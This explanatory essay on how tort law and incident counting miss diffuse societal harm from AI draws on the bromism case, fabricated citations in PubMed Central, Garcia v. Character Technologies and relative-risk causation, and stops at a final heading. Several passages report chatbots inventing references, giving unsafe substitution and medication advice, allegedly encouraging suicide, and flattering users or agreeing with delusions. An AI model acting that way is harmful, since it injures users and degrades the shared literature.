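# Why injury-based accounting misses diffuse societal damage from AI

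## What counts as an injury, and what is diffuse societal harm?

Most systems that deal with harm from products and technologies work one case at a time. A court hears a plaintiff's claim, a drug regulator receives a report about a patient, and the editors of an AI incident database write up a mishap that reached the news. *Injury-based accounting* estimates a technology's harm by adding up such cases, each with a victim or damaged property, an event and a suspected cause. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to AI is *diffuse harm*, which spreads so widely or thinly that no single case shows it. Examples would be a scientific literature in which false references slowly become more common, and a benefits office whose staff can no longer tell whether the software's decisions are right. Researchers disagree about how much diffuse harm is happening, partly because the usual counts do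 not show whether it is.

### Two examples

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department in 2024 and said his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was more than two hundred times the top of the normal range. He had used sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months, after reading in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can stand in for chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the conversation log, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and no specific health warning. This makes ChatGPT's part in the poisoning plausible, though nobody can now establish what the man read.

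The case still fits a case-by-case record well, because it has a victim, a suspected cause and an event. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, lists it as *ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute*. The entry gives an unnamed patient as the harmed party, OpenAI and ChatGPT as the alleged source, and 5 August 2025 as the date. That is the date of the medical article, since the doctors did not give the exact day he fell ill, so the event is dated a year late.

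PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, is a harder example. A team led by Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), 4,046 of them, spread over 2,810 papers, pointed to publications that do not exist. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. The share of papers containing such a reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

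The timing is consistent with AI writing tools being a cause, since they often invent plausible references. The team said that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive indexes might also have contributed. Earlier reviews had already found some error in roughly one in four references in medical journals, though a wrong page number is a much smaller fault than citing a study that nobody ran.

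Topaz is concerned about patients whose doctors rely on evidence that does not exist, but the team audited references and did not look for harmed patients. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents automatically from the news. It recorded the whole audit as one entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Fabricated Citations Undermine Biomedical Research Integrity* (2026), dated five days after the audit's publication. A second entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026), followed nine days later for a different study that had estimated more than 146,000 fake citations. A count of entries would give each of these the same weight as one poisoned man, and would date three years of gradual change to May 2026.

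A stricter scheme might record no harm. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, require coders to identify the living entity harmed. This can be "society", in the sense of a broad population, but never a website or data. If the material shows no harm to a living entity, the coder must enter "no harm". Someone coding the archive would therefore have to identify injured people or enter "no harm".

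Tort law, product liability and adverse-event reporting all start from a victim, an event and a suspected cause. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them for compensation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts it among the frameworks that already apply to AI companies, but notes that AI harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices. Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products. Under adverse-event reporting, doctors, patients and manufacturers notify a regulator when someone comes to harm after taking a medicine or using a medical device, so that the regulator can look for patterns. A plaintiff has to establish the cause, while a doctor filing a report need only suspect it. The bromide case has a victim, an event and a suspected cause, but the archive has little more than a suspected cause.

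### Individual, collective and societal harm

Much of the later discussion relies on a distinction drawn by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and distinguishes harms by whose interest is set back.

Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. When police or a shop use it and wrongly single out one person, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of the harms to everyone of colour whom the system treats this way, even if they are strangers to one another. *Societal harm* is a setback to an interest that society at large holds. Everybody, whatever their skin colour and whether or not the system ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha holds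 that this interest differs from the interest in not suffering discrimination oneself, so harm to it goes "over and above the sum of individual interests".

European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often do not. The *knowledge gap problem* is that people do not find out about the practices. AI systems are opaque, companies are seldom open about using them, and even someone who suspects discrimination will struggle to show that it happened and what caused it. The *threshold problem* is that the harm to any one person may be too small to justify a challenge. The *egocentrism problem* is that people consent in exchange for a service, which weakens the position of anyone who might have acted on their behalf. EU data protection law lets certain organisations file complaints for others, but they must still show that the practice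 infringed a particular person's right.

Egocentrism is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most important for societal harm, because the person who consents is often not the one harmed. Smuha's example is political profiling. A user may be content to hand over personal data, while the profiles built from it help someone manipulate other voters who did not consent.

In economics, a negative *externality* is harm that an activity imposes on people who are neither buying nor selling. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger drivers, who can shop for a safer car, and pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties such as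 pedestrians, because it may not reduce their sales. Liability law can make companies pay for some of that harm.

Some externalities are not diffuse. A pedestrian hit by a vehicle has a broken leg, a date and a suspect vehicle, and can sue. False references are also an externality, since they save the author an afternoon and harm later readers, but no reader can point to a comparable injury. The idea of externality explains why people keep doing the damage, but not why it goes uncounted. Splitting diffuse harm into three forms helps explain that.

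### Three forms of diffuse harm

*Small harms to many* are losses too slight for any one person to pursue but large in total. Suppose a chatbot invents a reference, an author pastes it into a paper, and a reader spends twenty minutes looking for the study. The reader knows they lost time and could identify the paper responsible, so they have everything needed for a case except a motive to file one over twenty minutes. This is Smuha's threshold problem. In her terms, the total is a collective harm, and in principle one could find it by asking enough readers.

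*Statistical harm* is a rise in the rate of something that also happens without AI, such as psychosis, so nobody can trace a particular case to AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of risk for conditions such as psychosis or mania. It treats this as a population-level effect of conversations that each fall below the bar for an incident. The figure alone doesn't establish that effect, because some of those people would show the same signs without ChatGPT, and we can't tell how many without a rate for comparable non-users. If a good comparison did find an excess, real people would have suffered grave injuries, unlike the reader who lost twenty minutes, but nobody could say which patients they were.

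The same method works on references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in four collections of scientific papers. Even before language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) came into wide use, some references matched no known publication because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The researchers took that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI, which came to 146,932 references for 2025, projected from data up to August. They do not say which individual references are invented.

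For PubMed Central, they estimate an excess of 8,140 in August 2025 alone, about twice what the Columbia team found in more than three years of papers. The Columbia team counted only references it could individually judge fake, after several filters against false alarms, which probably explains a good part of the gap. But the excess also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. Still, the comparison suggests how much the result can depend on whether one counts cases or measures rates.

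*Harm to a shared good* is damage to something people hold in common, such as public knowledge or trust in courts, and it need not injure any identifiable person. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) cites research on fake online content, which can lower people's general trust without directly harming any of them. Smuha calls this kind of harm societal harm. Better tracing and cheaper complaints would not help much, since there may be no injured person to find.

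Researchers writing about AI focus mostly on two shared goods. One is a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge, and a decline in that ability is called *epistemic degradation*. The false references in PubMed Central may be an example, depending on whether publishers and readers can catch them. A literature with more errors but much better screening could be as reliable as before.

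*Institutional erosion* is a gradual loss of the expertise, checking capacity or legitimacy that bodies such as courts, universities and journals depend on. Smuha describes how this could happen in public administration. An official signs off on a decision suggested by an AI system, lacks the knowledge to assess it, and has a backlog that makes careful review seem like mere delay. The official remains responsible on paper. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites North Carolina's AI roadmap, which warns that using AI could "compromise the integrity of benefits eligibility determinations". The roadmap elsewhere reports complaints and losses and identifies the elderly and children as the people most harmed, but its passage on benefits mentions no victim or wrongdoer.

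Worries about AI's effects on information and democracy are common in the academic literature. Both are among the 13 categories of systemic risk into which Uuk and colleagues sorted 86 papers. They recorded the risks scholars had described without judging whether they were plausible, so the list is evidence of concern but not of damage.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, write that gradual harm is easy to overlook because it involves no striking event and is hard to attribute and measure. They caution that a harm may be present even if it is hard to detect, but that not every change in people who use AI is a harm. Some studies, for instance, found that users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while afterwards. Li and colleagues ask anyone who alleges gradual harm to specify the adverse outcome first and then test its relation to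 AI use, which seems the right standard for all three forms.

### Is societal harm only many individual harms?

A sceptic can accept most of this and still reject the last category. A society consists of people, the sceptic argues, so if courts become less trustworthy, that is bad because particular people lose cases they should have won, settle for less than they are owed, or lie awake worrying. Once all these harms are counted, there is no further harm to society. On this view, societal harm is a large number of individual harms badly described, and describing them this way is a mistake because a claim that names no victim is very hard to refute.

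Smuha's reply turns on who holds the interest. The integrity of the justice system matters to people who appear before a court and equally to people who never set foot in one. A litigant who receives an unjust ruling has suffered one thing, and the erosion of the rule of law is another, with different content and a different set of people affected. Hence she treats societal harm as a type of its own, and refers in a footnote to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who regarded society as an entity in its own right. The analogy she leans on is pollution, where harm from a practice in one city reaches people in other countries and people not yet born, and where the law long ago stopped depending on injured individuals to come forward. (Her proposals for AI borrow from environmental law in the same spirit.)

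Smuha's reply shows only that a system affects more people than those directly subjected to it. A sceptic can still count the harm person by person, because everyone, including people who never go to court, has an individual interest in living under fair courts. To show that societal harm is more than the sum of these individual harms, Smuha would have to defend Durkheim's view of society or something like it, and does not do so in the footnote.

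Even if the sceptic is right, little would change in how harm is counted. The losses on the extended list are tiny, nobody can date them, and most of the people affected don't know they have lost anything, so the losses will never appear in court dockets or reporting forms. The dispute matters more for deciding what to measure instead. If the sceptic is right, a good enough survey of individuals would in principle capture the whole loss. On Smuha's view, even a perfect survey would miss part of it, so someone has to measure the condition of the courts or the archive directly.

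## What must an injured person prove against an AI company?

A claimant must prove the case in court while the defendant tries to disprove it. People who blame an AI product for an injury usually bring two kinds of claim. A *negligence* claim alleges that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused harm. A *product liability* claim concerns the product itself. In most US states, the seller of a defective product is liable even if it was careful, a rule called *strict liability*. The details vary by state, but the outline is similar nationwide.

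Moen (2026) reviewed court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on the website of the app maker Veisund, and found only one substantive ruling on how these claims apply to a chatbot. It concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted to it within a couple of months. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case. A judge has to treat the complaint's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling shows what a claimant must allege but leaves open whether Garcia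 could have proved it.

### Negligence, step by step

The claimant has to show that the company owed a *duty*, an obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing that kind of harm. Florida law imposes no general duty to prevent another person's suicide. Taking custody of a person, as a hospital does, can create one, but Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. The court instead relied on Florida precedent that any activity creating a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" brings a duty with it, provided the defendant can control the risk. Because Garcia alleged at length that the defendants knew the app's dangers, the court found that releasing it to the public was enough to create a duty.

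Other defendants still contest this step. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

*Breach* means falling short of reasonable care. Judges often explain the standard with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose an age check would cost a companion app $2 million a year, including lost customers, and that without it the app has a 50% chance each year of causing a death that a jury would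 value at $10 million. *P* × *L* is then $5 million, so leaving out the check is careless. Garcia's complaint alleged similar omissions, including that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. In principle, *L* could include losses to everyone the product affects, even people who would never sue, but the remaining steps exclude most of those losses.

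For *factual cause*, the claimant must show that the injury would probably not have happened but for the breach. Garcia had her son's messages, which is more evidence than many claimants have, but the defendants could have pointed to other possible causes. His therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the chatbot, attributed his troubles to social media. His parents had confiscated his phone a few days before he died. A jury would have had to decide whether he would have died anyway. Factual cause is harder to prove for a claimant whose main evidence is that chatbots raise the rate of a common illness.

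*Proximate cause* limits liability to harm closely enough connected to the carelessness. Courts ask whether the risk of that kind of harm is what made the conduct careless, and whether someone else's independent act intervened. Suicide has often defeated claims because courts treated it as the dead person's own act. Garcia responded by alleging that the defendants foresaw the danger. Proximate cause also matters in claims about a missing warning, because a parent who would have ignored the warning cannot claim that its absence caused the harm. The defendants wanted Garcia to show a record of monitoring her son's technology or reading software warnings, but the court accepted her allegation that she would have kept him off the app had she known of the dangers.

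The final step is *damage*, which is clear in Garcia's case because her son died. Florida lets the parents of a dead child recover for their grief as part of a wrongful-death claim. But the court permanently dismissed Garcia's separate claim for her own distress. The conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, which typically requires offensive physical contact, and it was directed at her son while she was not present.

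### Which losses count as damage

A person who suffers bodily injury or property damage can also claim for the losses that follow from it, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Without such injury or damage, these losses usually go uncompensated, and courts call the financial ones *pure economic loss*. If a contractor carelessly cuts a power line and the outage ruins a factory's furnace, the contractor must pay the factory. A neighboring factory that loses only a day's production usually gets nothing, even if it lost more money.

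The classic reason comes from a 1931 New York case. Auditors had carelessly certified a company's accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the auditors liable for negligence because that would expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", a phrase that nearly defines diffuse harm. Courts have since allowed claims by people who relied on careless information, but generally only by the limited group the supplier meant to guide. Fraud and defamation have separate rules, which allow claimants to recover purely financial losses.

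Courts are similarly reluctant to compensate distress without physical injury. States differ on when someone can recover for it, and many require that the claimant suffered some physical impact, was in immediate danger, or saw a close relative being harmed.

The court also let Garcia seek a refund of the $9.99 a month her son had paid for the premium version, and the value of the personal data the company had collected from him. It allowed a claim under Florida's consumer protection statute as well, since many of the characters claimed to be real people. Few people would hire a lawyer over losses this small, and these claims reached court because they were part of a lawsuit over her son's death.

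Institutions have had less success suing over costs they bear because other people were injured. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the panel agreed with the lower court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance.

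### Defective design, and whether a chatbot is a product

A design-defect claim concerns the product's design rather than the company's carelessness. Courts use two tests. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the *risk-utility* test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which usually means that a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost. In California, a claimant can use either test. If the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which considerably helps claimants who don't know how the product works internally. The claimant must still prove causation and damage.

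These rules developed around physical goods such as cars, water heaters and chairs, and the defendants in *Garcia* argued that a chatbot app is a service. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They rejected product liability claims from relatives who blamed Dungeons & Dragons or violent video games for a death, because the games' ideas and images were not products. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify mushrooms that turned out to be poisonous. The court ruled for the publisher because the encyclopedia's contents were not a product and the publisher had no duty to check them.

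The Florida District Court treated Character.AI as a product so far as a claim arises from defects in the app, but not so far as it arises from "ideas or expressions within the app". It counted missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms as design. The court borrowed the distinction from a case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit someone. It acknowledged that conversations may ultimately have caused the harm, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged defects. The same could be said of nearly anything a chatbot writes, so it is hard to tell how much the distinction would matter at a trial.

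The defendants also argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech, which would have barred the whole suit. The court was "not prepared" to hold that so early in the case. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome of such suits. He also said plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

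### How the suits have ended

The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and in October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again. The terms are not on the docket. Moen found that three other family suits against the company ended the same way, and that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

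Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before the *Garcia* dismissal. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and said it would wind the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer.

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. In the best known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, allege that ChatGPT caused his suicide. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, plus wrongful death and unfair competition. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 such cases, including *Raine*, be coordinated so that they could share evidence and legal rulings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused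 suicides* (2026). More have followed, including four that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed on a single day in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The closest completed trial to an AI case was about addictive social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded one plaintiff $6 million against Meta and YouTube. The verdict shows that a jury can find every part of a claim proven, including what caused a mental illness, when the claim is about how a platform works. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. Social media companies mostly carry other people's words, while a chatbot's words come from the company's own system. That might make blame easier to assign, unless a higher court decides that those words are protected speech.

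That trial was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps the parties to many similar suits judge what theirs are worth. The next one ended in settlements before a verdict. Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026) reports that YouTube settled with a minor in June. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October and Snap the following Monday. Settlements compensate people sooner and more reliably than trials do, but they don't establish whether the product caused the injury. A count of court findings against chatbot companies will therefore be zero, while a count of suits will include untested allegations.

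### The European list of damage

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, lists the losses that qualify for compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and only natural persons can claim. The directive expressly treats software as a product, which settles for Europe a point the defendants disputed in *Garcia*, though its preamble says that information is not a product. The table compares the directive's list with the usual position in American negligence and product liability law.

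| Loss | United States | EU Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological illness without bodily injury | Sometimes, depending on the state | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Distress short of illness | Rarely | Only as a consequence of a listed kind of damage, where national law allows |
| Damage to property | Yes, but usually not to the defective product itself | Yes, except to the product itself or to property used only for work |
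| Destroyed or corrupted data | Unsettled | Yes, unless used for work |
| Purely financial loss | Usually not | Not on its own |
| Damage to a shared good, such as public knowledge | No | No |

The directive also helps claimants prove their case by letting courts order the company to disclose evidence. A court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

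A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have extended similar help to claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. Without it, such claims depend on the laws of each member state, which vary. The withdrawal is a real loss for people whose injuries are hard to trace. It matters less for diffuse harm, because the directive would have made proof easier without adding new kinds of damage to national law.

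### A claim for degraded public knowledge

An American medical society that writes treatment guidelines might sue the maker of a popular chatbot over the false references in PubMed Central. The society would say that invented references have made the literature less reliable, and that its staff now spend months each year checking papers by hand. Its main evidence would be the Columbia team's audit.

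Breach might be the easiest element for the society to prove. Developers have known for years that language models invent references, and a chatbot with access to a library catalogue can look each one up before presenting it. If the check costs little to run, *B* is small, and a jury could well find a company careless for leaving it out.

Duty is much harder to prove. The danger is foreseeable, but the complaint is about false information, and courts usually limit liability for careless information to the people it was meant to guide. That group may include the author who asked the chatbot for sources, but almost certainly not someone who reads the author's paper a year later. The society can instead argue that the chatbot's design is defective, using the reasoning in *Garcia* to blame the missing look-up feature rather than the words. The company would reply that a false reference is the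 clearest example of a harmful expression within the app.

To prove factual cause, the society would have to show that this company's chatbot invented the references. Neither the audit nor the estimate of excess references traces any reference to a particular chatbot. To prove proximate cause, the society would have to explain why the company should pay when an author pasted in the reference without checking it, and reviewers and editors then let it through. A court might accept that these lapses were foreseeable, since they happen so often.

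Better evidence could let the society prove causation. Companies could keep searchable records of the references their chatbots produce, and the society could match them against the archive. Even with perfect records and a sympathetic judge, the claim would still fail because the society has not suffered the right kind of damage. Its extra staff costs are pure economic loss, while strict product liability in most states requires physical harm to a person or to property. Nobody owns the reliability of the medical literature, so harm to it is not property damage. If a court made an exception, the society would recover only its own checking costs, perhaps a few salaries a year. The case would not cover the loss to every other reader.

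A similar fault can easily lead to a lawsuit when it kills someone. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse the company of in effect practising medicine without a licence. If a patient died because a doctor relied on a study invented by AI, the family could also sue the AI company, though they would probably sue the doctor first. Damages would be based on the death, and the state of the medical literature would come up only in explaining how it happened.

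### Can lawsuits reduce harm that they do not count?

Defenders of tort law can accept all of this and still argue that lawsuits are worthwhile. Lawsuits compensate people with serious injuries, which is worth doing whatever happens to the literature. They let claimants demand internal documents, which can reveal what a company knew. They also give companies a reason to make products safer for everyone, including users who will never sue. If the same design decisions cause both the countable injuries and the diffuse harm, suing over the injuries might reduce both.

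The argument is strongest for statistical harm. If OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to agree with delusions because it feared more suits like *Raine*, the change would reach every user at risk of psychosis or mania, including people whose illness no court could trace to a chatbot. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state attorneys general now suing OpenAI complain of flattery and imitation of emotion in some of its models. Removing those features would alter every conversation.

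Whether an injury lawsuit also helps protect public knowledge depends on how the company responds. After a suit over medication advice, it could make its chatbot invent fewer facts of any kind, which would also reduce false references. Or it could have the chatbot decline questions about doses and add a warning, which is probably cheaper but does nothing for the literature. Both prevent the next suit, so litigation gives the company equal reason to choose either. Safety staff also have limited time, and a company under threat of litigation may move them from diffuse problems to those that lead to legal claims.

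The economics of deterrence suggests the same limit. If a company pays for only a fraction *p* of the harm it does, its expected bill for harm *H* is *pH*, which gives it too little reason to take care. Multiplying damages by 1/*p* would correct this. If one victim in ten sues successfully, for example, that victim should receive ten times the loss. Punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss, can partly make this correction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Ramakrishnan cites below, argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. But for harm to a shared good, *p* is zero, so no multiplier can make the company pay for it. A court would have to add an amount for the damage to society to some injured person's award, and it would have to decide how large that damage was when nobody has measured it.

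In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave the chance that those who cause harm will not be sued as one of the main reasons to prefer regulation to liability. One of his examples was harm spread so widely that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Another of his reasons was that some companies cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A company close to insolvency has little to lose from one more lawsuit. Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows that an AI company can run out of money while families are suing it, though it does not show that the company's settlements caused the bankruptcy.

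Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a qualified defence of negligence. He thinks it suits general-purpose AI better than the alternatives do, partly because it accounts for the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. He would have courts extend it in two ways. Companies would owe a duty of care covering economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. And when a model behaves that way, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, the claimant could go to a jury without further proof of breach. These rules would strengthen the claim of someone swindled by a chatbot. They would help the medical society less, because a person who invents a reference commits research misconduct but seldom a crime or a tort against its readers.

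He also thinks that liability can make companies less willing to study their own products. The *Garcia* ruling shows how this could happen. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and the court let the claim proceed largely because Google employees had researched the dangers of the company's language models. The allegations that the defendants knew the risks also helped establish their duty of care. Google would have been in a stronger position on the aiding and abetting claim if its employees had not done that research.

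Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate their risks. The problem is worse for diffuse harm. A grieving family may find the messages on a phone and investigate even if the company never did. Nobody discovers a small change in the behaviour of millions of users by accident, and often only the company that holds the conversations can look for it.

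## How can harm be certain in the statistics and unprovable in every case?

Suppose a company searches its records and finds that people who use its chatbot develop psychosis 30% more often than similar people who don't. A user who develops psychosis and sues will probably lose, because most such users would have developed it without the chatbot. US courts have faced this problem for decades in cases about drugs, chemicals and radiation, and they would probably treat AI the same way.

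### General and specific causation

*Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) defines *general causation* as whether a product could have caused the claimant's injury, and *specific causation* as whether it did. A claimant must prove both. The guide is a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for US federal judges.

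General causation is a claim about a population, while specific causation is a claim about one person. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) illustrates specific causation with John Smith, who has cancer after exposure to the chemical TCE. To hold that TCE caused his cancer, a court has to decide what would have happened to him without the exposure.

Medical evidence can sometimes show what made a particular person ill. According to *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), toxicological studies alone rarely show directly that a chemical caused one person's disease, but a high enough level of lead or carbon monoxide in the blood is an exception. Blood tests also showed what had poisoned the man with bromism. A few illnesses, called *signature diseases*, occur only after one kind of exposure. Asbestosis is the standard example, though *Signature Diseases in the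 New Reference Manual* (Tortini, 2026), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, points out that doctors can mistake other scarring of the lungs for it. Psychosis has many causes, and no blood test shows whether a chatbot was one of them. A claimant whose messages don't settle the question has to rely on statistics.

### From a rate to a probability

The *relative risk* (RR) is the rate of an outcome among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people not exposed. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) gives the example of a 1950s study of British doctors. Those who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, so the RR was about 10.

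Many US courts convert this number into the probability that the exposure caused a given case. Out of every ten lung cancer deaths among those smokers, one would have happened anyway and nine are extra. Without further information about a particular smoker, the probability that smoking caused the death is nine in ten. In general:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A claimant in a civil case has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above one half. The formula gives a probability that high only when RR exceeds 2, so some courts require the exposure to have more than doubled the risk.

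The handbook's first edition stated this threshold in 1994, and defence lawyers quickly took it up, as Tortini recounts. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that under California law a claimant who relies on statistics needs an RR above 2. That reading does not bind California's own courts, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are. Other courts treat 2 as a starting point and accept a lower figure given further evidence about the claimant. Green and colleagues were cautious about this use of statistics, which they described as the work of courts and commentators, not epidemiologists. The new edition has a revised epidemiology chapter with some new authors, but Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* reports that much of the old text carries over.

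### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them would develop a certain illness each year even if the chatbot did not exist. That makes 100,000 cases a year.

If the relative risk is 1.3, users suffer 130,000 cases, of which 30,000 are extra. The probability that the chatbot caused any given case is 30,000 / 130,000, or 23%. Each claimant probably fell ill for some other reason, so all 130,000 claims fail and the company pays nothing for the 30,000 extra illnesses.

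If the RR is 2.1, users suffer 210,000 cases, of which 110,000 are extra, and the probability that the chatbot caused any given case is 52%. All 210,000 claims succeed, including those of the 100,000 people who would have been ill anyway, so the company pays for nearly twice the harm it did. Between an RR of 2.0 and 2.1, the chatbot causes 10,000 more illnesses, but the number of successful claims rises from none to 210,000 because the probability crosses the 50% threshold.

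The example also shows why common outcomes are the hardest to sue over. Suppose the illness were rare, with only 100 background cases among the users, and the chatbot added 1,000 more. The RR would be 11, and there would be a 91% chance that the chatbot had caused any given claimant's illness. The company would lose every lawsuit, even though it had caused only a thirtieth of the harm for which it paid nothing at an RR of 1.3.

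Claimants can improve their odds by ruling out other causes. If genes account for half of the background cases and a claimant's test is clear, only 50,000 background cases remain against the 30,000 extra ones, and the probability rises from 23% to 37.5%, which is still too low to prove causation. At an RR of 1.3, a claimant would have to exclude causes responsible for more than 70% of the background, which is hard for an illness whose causes doctors only partly understand. Skipping an obvious test can also weaken a claim. Tortini mentions a 2025 trial in Illinois in which the jury found for the drug maker Boehringer after a claimant with colorectal cancer had not tested for a genetic mutation.

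An average can also hide a group that the product harms much more than it harms others. Green and colleagues quote an illustration in which an RR of 1.5 comes from a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The probability of causation is 80% in the vulnerable tenth and only 9% in the rest. If researchers could identify the vulnerable people in advance, perhaps by a history of mania, those people's claims would succeed.

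All of this assumes that the RR is correct. Chatbot users differ from non-users in many ways, and early psychosis may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot more. Several epidemiologists whom Green and colleagues cite distrust any RR below 2, or even 3, unless it comes from a randomised trial, because hidden differences between the groups can easily produce one that size. Trials can settle the question, as they did for the painkiller Vioxx and heart disease, but researchers cannot ethically assign people to something they expect to hurt them. A modest RR can therefore leave a claimant unable to prove even general causation.

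Regulators need less proof of causation than courts do. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote in the 1980s that an agency may ban a toxic substance even if the probability of a causal link is very low, but a court needs a probability above 50%.

### Why the formula can understate the probability

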